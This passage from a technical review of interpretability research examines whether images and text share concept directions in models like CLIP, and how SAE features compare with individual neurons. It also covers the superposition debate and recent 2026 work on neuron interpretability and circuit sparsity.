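| Word "spider" | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) |
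| Word "tower" | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The picture of the spider has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the word "spider" and 0 with the word "tower", so the model labels it correctly. But its similarity with the picture of the tower is 0.64, so a search for the spider picture that ranked pictures and words together would return the picture of the tower before the word "spider". The layout is the same in both modalities, since the two pictures are 0.85 apart and so are the two words.

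In this example, the two modalities also share a direction despite the gap. Moving from "tower" to "spider" adds (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0) in either modality, so a probe trained on pictures to tell the two apart would also work on words.

That isn't guaranteed. If the first two numbers of each word were rotated by 90 degrees, "spider" would become (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) and "tower" would become (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). The words would still be 0.85 apart, but the step from "tower" to "spider" would be at right angles to the same step in pictures, and the probe would fail. CLIP's training rules out a rotation this large, because the picture of the tower would then match "spider" better than "tower", but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The size of the gap, the agreement in layout and the agreement in direction are therefore separate measurements, and test 3 measures only the agreement in direction.

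Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that even a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start out apart. A gap appears even if both encoders receive identical data, so it does not require a difference in modality.

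Training then preserves the gap. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss rose. They also trained two models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where they had removed almost all of it at the start. A simulation with six image-text pairs and a low temperature suggested one reason. The loss was lower with a gap only when two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own, which is common in real data.

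Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other explanations, including insufficient training and unequal information in pictures and captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed several of the suggested causes but still ended with a gap. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models still often have a pronounced gap.

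Closing the gap between image and text regions after training doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of everyday photographs from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap, and on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing it. Moving the two regions closer together also can't correct a rotation between them.

### Examples of sharing within one model

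The best-known example of a shared direction comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activity from the model's middle layer. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on activity from text.

This resembles test 3, but a response shows only that the two patterns overlap, not that they point in the same direction. We also can't infer from one striking feature how many others respond to pictures.

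The evidence that models share features across languages is more systematic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used mostly the same features in all three languages to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, while other features tracked the language of the question and helped select the word for the answer. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and the proportion of shared features was more than twice that in a smaller model. "Small" and its Chinese equivalent have no letters in common, so spelling can't explain the shared features. Both words are still text, though, and enter the model in the same way.

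Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to other kinds of input in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, named after the hub-and-spokes model of the brain. They propose that a language model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby places in its intermediate layers, whatever form the inputs take. Equivalent inputs in different languages produced similar activity in these layers. The researchers could also decode this activity into words from the model's main training language, usually English, even when the input was in another language. They found the same tendency for arithmetic, computer code, images and sound.

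Images and text may also share representations of tasks inside a model. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied tasks such as naming a country's capital. They took the activity that represented the task after the model read text examples and inserted it while the model processed a picture. The model then often performed the task on the picture. So it can use a task representation from text when processing a picture, although it might use a different one when the examples are pictures.

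### Do separately trained models agree?

A more ambitious claim is that models trained separately can represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows of the reality that the networks learn to model.

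Directions in two separate models can't be compared directly, because unit 1 in one has nothing to do with unit 1 in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared layouts. They gave captioned pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture $i$, they found the $k$ pictures with the nearest embeddings, $\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i)$, and for its caption, the $k$ nearest captions, $\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)$. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

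$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that match, averaged over all pictures. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also had higher scores with vision models. The highest scores reached only 0.16, so on average 1.6 of 10 neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real disagreement.

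Their theoretical argument assumes an idealized world of separate events, each of which has exactly one picture and one description. They show that certain contrastive learners would arrive at embeddings whose dot products satisfy

$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If spiders and webs occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.3. Because pictures and descriptions match one to one, these probabilities are the same in both modalities, and so are the dot products.

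But rotating all of a model's embeddings leaves their dot products unchanged, so even in this ideal world the two models would agree on the layout but could still use different directions. The argument therefore implies that a simple map between the models exists, but not that test 3 would succeed without one. Real captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer captions improved agreement.

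Several groups have since questioned the evidence. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that agreement depends on how similar the two modalities are and how much of their information overlaps. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, reports that some measures of similarity rise with a model's width and depth even without real agreement. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired inputs, the trend towards agreement on the overall layout largely disappeared, but the trend for nearest neighbours remained. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the models don't agree on how far apart even these neighbours are.

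In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to test even that. The picture nearest to a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, because such a small collection has nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell much less, so agreement was still possible in the larger collection.

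The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours increased in proportion to the collection, to 1% of it, or 150,000 out of 15 million. That is enough to include many different kinds of car. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original score and Gröger's "local" agreement both seem to reflect broad categories. The improvement with better language models also levelled off for recent models on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense.

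Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for a large set of photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They then correlated the distances between all pairs of photographs with the distances between all pairs of captions. This correlation was only 51–58% as high as the one between two vision models.

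They conclude that pictures and text share coarse structure but differ in the details. Their figures for photographs show a less clear distinction. Between categories, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within categories, it was 77–85% of the level for vision models. Agreement therefore seems incomplete at both levels, although the experiment with 15 million pictures shows that it rarely extends to the closest neighbours.

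Any measure of this kind also faces a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If a neuron responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, the correlations fit "spider" and "spider or Spider-Man" equally well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities align, but argues that this is no reason to conclude that they converge on an underlying reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests reporting which criteria a pair of models meets, on a scale from strict to loose, instead of asking only whether the models agree.

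In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a vision model to a language model without changing either. A rotation between the two scored 0.35 on a standard measure of caption quality, while a more complex trained connection scored 0.56. This suggests that a rotation recovers only part of the correspondence between the two models, but it is weak evidence about concepts because the trained connection also passed extra visual information to the language model.

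### Two dictionaries for one set of concepts

CLIP's encoders share an embedding space, so their directions can be compared without a map. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, do this with a model in which a picture and its caption contain the same concepts but build their embeddings from different dictionaries:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$$

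Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image embedding, $\mathbf{y}$ is the text embedding, and $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, which is zero for most concepts. The unit vectors $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$ are the directions for concept $i$ in images and text. If an image of a jet in the sky and its caption both have strengths of 2 for "jet" and 1 for "sky", then $\mathbf{x} = 2\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{jet}} + \boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{sky}}$ and $\mathbf{y} = 2\boldsymbol{\psi}_{\text{jet}} + \boldsymbol{\psi}_{\text{sky}}$. Test 3 checks whether $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i = \boldsymbol{\psi}_i$.

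Suppose the image direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and the text direction $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ for "jet" have a cosine similarity of $\rho = 0.44$, and a researcher trains one SAE on both modalities. For simplicity, the SAE keeps only its strongest feature for each input. If it has room for two "jet" features, the best solution is to give one the direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and the other $\boldsymbol{\psi}$. A picture of a jet activates the first feature with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.44, so the SAE keeps the first. For the word "jet", the strengths are reversed, so it keeps the second. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the picture and the word share no active feature. Someone who looked only at the features would conclude that the model represents jets in two unrelated ways.

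If the SAE has to use a single feature for both, the best choice is the direction halfway between them. It then loses a share of each embedding's squared length equal to

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{1-0.44}{2} = 0.28$$

The SAE can avoid this loss of 28% by splitting the concept into a picture feature and a text feature, so ordinary training leads to a split whenever the dictionary is large enough. Splitting $n$ concepts this way takes $2n$ features. If the SAE has fewer, it merges directions that are close, whether or not they stand for the same concept. For example, the picture direction for "jet" might share a feature with the picture direction for "helicopter" instead of the text direction for "jet".

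Other researchers have added a term to the training loss that rewards an SAE for using the same features for a picture and its caption. For a single concept, Lee and colleagues prove that a weak reward changes nothing, while a stronger one forces the feature to point halfway between the image and text directions, which reduces accuracy. Under one of the two methods they analysed, an even stronger reward switches the feature off.

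### How far apart are the directions?

To measure the angle, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They paired an image feature with a text feature if the two tended to be active for the same picture and caption. In CLIP and three similar models, even the most correlated pairs usually had clearly different directions. For example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58.

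Two SAEs might learn different features just because training is noisy. To control for this, the researchers trained two SAEs with different random seeds on each modality and compared pairs of features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.6.

| SAEs compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.83 |
| Text and text | 0.83 |
| Image and text | 0.44 |

Noise explains only a small part of the difference. If the errors of the SAEs are independent, correcting for them raises the similarity across modalities from 0.44 to about 0.53. As a separate check, Lee and colleagues paired features by object instead of by correlated activity. For each of 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in photographs, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The mean similarity of these pairs was 0.49.

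These values are still far from zero. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the size of the smaller CLIP models' embeddings, rarely have a similarity above 0.1. The values happen to be close to the rough estimates for pictures and names in the human MTL, but those estimates concern which neurons are active, not directions learned by SAEs.

Similarity also varies a lot around this average. When Lee and colleagues kept only the 4% of pairs in which both features ranked among the 5% most reproducible across training runs, the average similarity rose to about 0.73. One possible explanation is that contrastive training puts more pressure on common concepts and so aligns them better, and SAEs also find them more reliably. If so, a rare concept is more likely to have clearly different directions for images and text, and a researcher who finds it in images should be less confident of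 finding it in text.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. This follows almost immediately from their model, because if every $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ equalled $\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$, a picture and its caption would have identical embeddings. But the proof assumes that the picture and caption contain exactly the same concepts. In the spider and tower example, the third and fourth numbers could instead be separate features for "this is a picture" and "this is text". "Spider" could then have a single direction despite the gap. The measured angles are better evidence than the proof, because the SAEs in the experiments include constant terms that can absorb a fixed offset between the modalities.

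Having separate dictionaries for images and text is less of a problem if researchers can match their features. Lee and colleagues paired each image feature with one text feature to maximize the total correlation. Using the matched features, they ranked a picture's correct caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both modalities. Of the 65 kinds of object, matching paired the right features for 29, while the single SAE used the same feature in both modalities for 16. In a further comparison, a map that could mix several features found the right caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching. A concept that takes one feature in pictures may therefore take several in text.

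### How many features respond to both?

Before Lee and colleagues, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, had trained single SAEs on both modalities for CLIP and three other models. They gave each feature a modality score:

$$\frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}}$$

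A score of 1 means that a feature responds only to images, 0 that it responds only to text, and 0.5 that it responds equally to both. Some features had scores around 0.5, but most were close to 0 or 1. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted the features by how strongly the model used them, almost all of the weight was near 0 or 1. They show the distribution but don't give the exact share of features that respond to both images and text.

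A feature can be active for only one modality even when its direction is present in both. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to guess whether an embedding came from a picture or a text. For many features that were active for only one modality, the guesses were barely better than chance. The SAE's limit on the number of active features can cause this. Suppose it keeps one feature per input, and "surfboard" has a strength of 0.5 for both a picture and its caption. If the strongest competing feature has a strength of 0.4 for the picture and 0.6 for the caption, the SAE keeps "surfboard" only for the picture. The modality score of "surfboard" is then 1, although its direction is equally present in both. A count of bimodal features can therefore underestimate how much the modalities share.

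The count also depends on which features a researcher includes. In one of the models, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the activity. These 512 had an average similarity of 0.92 across training runs, compared with 0.16 for all 4,096. Many of the rarely used features stood for sensible concepts, such as yaks, but they would often not reappear in a newly trained SAE.

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for image and text features that work together. They scored pairs of features by multiplying how often both were active for matching inputs by the cosine similarity of their directions. These scores linked one image feature for surfboards to a group of text features for related descriptions, which again suggests that concepts in pictures and text often don't correspond one to one.

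Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found few multimodal features in LLaVA-NeXT, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, even though pictures and words pass through the same layers in chat models. They examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE in layer 24. For each feature, another model described what the five images that activated it most had in common, and did the same for the texts. If the two descriptions were similar enough, the feature counted as multimodal. There were 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, which made up 4.6% of the features with a usable description and 2.6% of all 5,000.

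The number of features that count as multimodal depends heavily on the cut-off for similar descriptions. Only 249 features had descriptions in both modalities. Of these, 223 counted as multimodal with a looser cut-off of 0.7, and only 23 did with a stricter one of 0.9. The method may also make descriptions too similar, because the describing model saw the accompanying text when it described images and the accompanying images when it described text. But five examples per modality could easily miss a concept that a feature represents less strongly. The safest conclusion is that at most a few percent of the features in this sample were clearly bimodal.

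Some of the shortfall may come from how SAEs treat pictures. An ordinary SAE processes each patch of an image separately, so a feature for a park bench may also respond to patches of grass around it. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tried to prevent this in Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model from Alibaba. They grouped nearby patches that the model's attention linked, and added two penalties to the SAE's training. One penalizes features that are active in several groups, and the other penalizes groups that use many features.

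The penalties applied only to images, yet they also made the features' responses to text slightly more consistent. In layer 5, the share of features whose image and text descriptions matched rose by 4.3%. Across layers, cross-modal consistency improved by an average of 3.08%. These gains are small, and some matches may be wrong because language models wrote and compared the descriptions. Still, the gains show that the number of bimodal features depends partly on the SAE. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether a feature's direction was equally good for both modalities, and a single SAE can give a concept only one direction per feature.

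### Where in the network does sharing appear?

CLIP's image and text encoders have separate layers, so their activity is directly comparable only in the final embedding. Lee and colleagues measured all their angles there.

Researchers can compare a chat model's representations of pictures and words at every layer. These representations often start far apart, as they did in the system that connected BEIT to GPT-J. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a middle layer, languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and Wu and colleagues found their hub in the intermediate layers. Near the output, a model has to produce a specific word in a specific language, so there is less reason for the representation to stay independent of form.

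This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it combines different models and methods. Lanza and colleagues chose layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, about three quarters of the way through the network, because earlier work had found its visual features easiest to interpret, not because sharing peaks there. Liao and colleagues found some consistent features as early as layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL.

CLIP only partly passes test 3. A typical concept in text would register at a little under half strength along the same concept's picture direction, or closer to three quarters for the most reproducible features. Lee and colleagues tested only CLIP-style models, so chat models might do better or worse, and they name chat models such as LLaVA as an important next step. Training one SAE on picture tokens and another on words at each layer of a chat model, with two random seeds for each as a control, would give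 comparable figures.

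## Are a network's own neurons meaningful, or only combinations of them?

Most neurons in current language models seem to have a meaning that a person can put into words, but a model uses many of them together for almost everything it does. Between 2020 and 2023, many researchers concluded that neurons mixed too many meanings to study individually and that the meaningful units were directions combining many neurons, so they built SAEs. Several groups reexamined the question in 2026, and researchers disagree about how much of the earlier view is still right.

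### Why researchers turned from neurons to features

*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues later found a neuron in a single-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can infer little about the input from the activity of such a polysemantic neuron, and switching it off interferes with four unrelated things at once.

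The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, shows how two neurons could represent five concepts this way.

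Suppose activity can be positive or negative, and the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A concept that is active at strength 1 registers 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour's and −0.81 along the other two. A later neuron that ignores anything below 0.5 would identify it correctly. But if two concepts that aren't neighbours are active together, their activity adds up to a vector of length 0.62 in the direction of the concept between them. Each of the two active concepts registers only 0.19, so the network would miss both and detect the one between them, which is absent. In the blog post's example, "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

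Larger layers have far more room. Only $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, and the probability that its size exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ random directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs that are too close is less than $N^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that number is 1 or less, at least one arrangement has no such pair. There is therefore room for at least

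$$N = e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which keeps every pair within about 12 degrees of a right angle, 1,000 dimensions have room for at least 22,000 directions, and 2,000 dimensions for at least 485 million.

Features whose directions are not exactly orthogonal interfere with each other. When $k$ features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature registers the sum of $k$ small cosine similarities. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/1000}$. With 10 active features, the standard deviation is 0.1 and almost none of 22,000 inactive features would register above 0.5, but with 100 active features it is 0.32 and about 1,250 would. Dense patterns overloaded the simple memory network of Willshaw and colleagues in much the same way.

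Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks, including one that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons, and found that superposition can arise during training when each feature is rare in the data.

The same rarity makes it possible to recover the features. Normally, nobody could work out 4,096 feature strengths from the activity of 512 neurons, because infinitely many combinations would fit, but far fewer fit if most of the strengths are zero. Finding the exact solution can take so much computation that the network can't be doing it, so Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful method might find features the model can't access. They chose SAEs partly because an SAE is about as simple as an MLP layer.

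*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "spider" as (0.7, 0.7) and "tower" as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both concepts, even though the two directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found another explanation when they tried to prevent superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to several features can lower the loss. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time,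 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, even if A and B have nothing in common.

Anthropic had also tried an activation function called SoLU, which penalizes superposition. Models with SoLU performed worse until the researchers added a normalization step. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, that step may have allowed superposition to return through small activations. After these attempts, training an ordinary model and then decomposing its activity seemed more promising.

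### What a neuron adds

Studies from 2025 and 2026 pay more attention to what a neuron does when it is active. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In most current language models, an MLP neuron has the activation

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

and adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to the layer, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are two sets of input weights, and $\mathbf{w}$ is an output vector that stays the same for every input. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large, so the first factor works as a gate.

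If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3 and $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times $\mathbf{w}$. Positive and negative activations therefore have opposite effects, and different inputs produce them. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study each separately.

A neuron's output can be quite different from what activates it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Some neurons strengthen the direction they detect in the residual stream, while others weaken it. Strengthening neurons are most common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards weakening ones. A description based only on the texts that activate a neuron would leave out this difference.

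### Do single neurons have one job?

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since rejected that paper's conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the field misread its best-known examples. He estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

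The numbers from 2023 were very different. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it extends to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated inputs. Cammarata first described this pattern with Goh and colleagues in their 2021 article on CLIP. The pattern suggests how a neuron could come to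 respond to both pictures and words. A neuron that first detected pictures of spiders might extend to the printed word "spider" because the animal and the word often appear in the same image.

Cammarata also reinterprets the old evidence. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

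His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when he retrained it with newer architectural techniques and the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, not more unrelated ones. For example, one car neuron covered many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. If a network mixes unrelated things because it runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the worst mixtures. This is good evidence against superposition among that network's neurons, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more kinds of thing.

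The 90% figure is much less certain because it depends on what counts as a single function, and Cammarata warns against taking it too precisely. He describes a *Titanic* neuron that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and steam engines, so the neuron looks broader at a lower threshold. As with grandmother cells, a researcher who can choose the concept after seeing the responses will nearly always find one that fits. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be explained as detecting a V shape. Such an explanation is convincing only if it also predicts something new, such as a response to a V shape on its own.

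Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata himself accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

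In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which it plays a similar role into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

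They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron is highly active. Substituting the simulated activity for the real neuron repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of the most that any substitute could repair.
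- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. A description such as "American places" would pick out most passages that activate a Colorado neuron, because random text rarely mentions American places. The simulation is a better test, since a vague description would predict activity on the wrong tokens. It left a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

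Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs instead. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words each neuron's output vector tends to promote. A Jacobian describes how small changes in a model's activity would change something later in the model, and the J-lens averages these effects over many positions in many texts.

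A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model answers a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it answers one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has one simple effect on the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name John.

Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A larger share of neurons could still add unrelated concepts at different times, since a neuron could add one through its positive pole and another through its negative pole. The original J-lens may also have missed some second concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the lens's average, and that an improved version more reliably finds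 the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

Shone and Dunlap also took outputs from neurons in one layer and added them at another. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had worried that each layer might use its own coordinates, which would have made it impossible to compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20.

These descriptions may not extend far beyond the text that researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire articles, the pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the work but points out that researchers took up interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits ordinary text may not fit those situations. The selectivity of concept cells is similarly uncertain beyond the stimuli that researchers tested.

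### How many neurons does a model need at once?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons came mostly from how researchers had compared them. A few features were enough to explain a decision that seemed to take thousands of neurons. The number matters because even neurons that are easy to describe are almost useless to an interpretability researcher if every small decision takes a million of them.

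They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored each neuron's contribution to this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the activity of the rest with its average over the dataset. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

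$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that every neuron has its average activity. If the full model prefers the correct form by 5 points, the circuit by 4.8 and the fully averaged model by 1, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and keeping the others, to check that the preference disappeared.

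About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both checks, matching SAE features. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the outputs of an MLP block, not with the neurons inside it. A single active neuron adds a vector that can change every output, so a simple computation looks as though it involves thousands of units. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap with SAE features. RelP estimates each neuron's contribution in one step, while the usual method takes several and is noisy in deep models.

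Arora and colleagues found similarly small groups of neurons for a two-step question, in which the model has to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Some neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features because they are part of the model. An SAE only approximates the model's activity, and researchers can't interpret the part it leaves out.

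Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the researchers silenced the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 before, this would mean that the model typically gave the correct token about 6% less probability.

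That result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, an online group of researchers, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose steeply.

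| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

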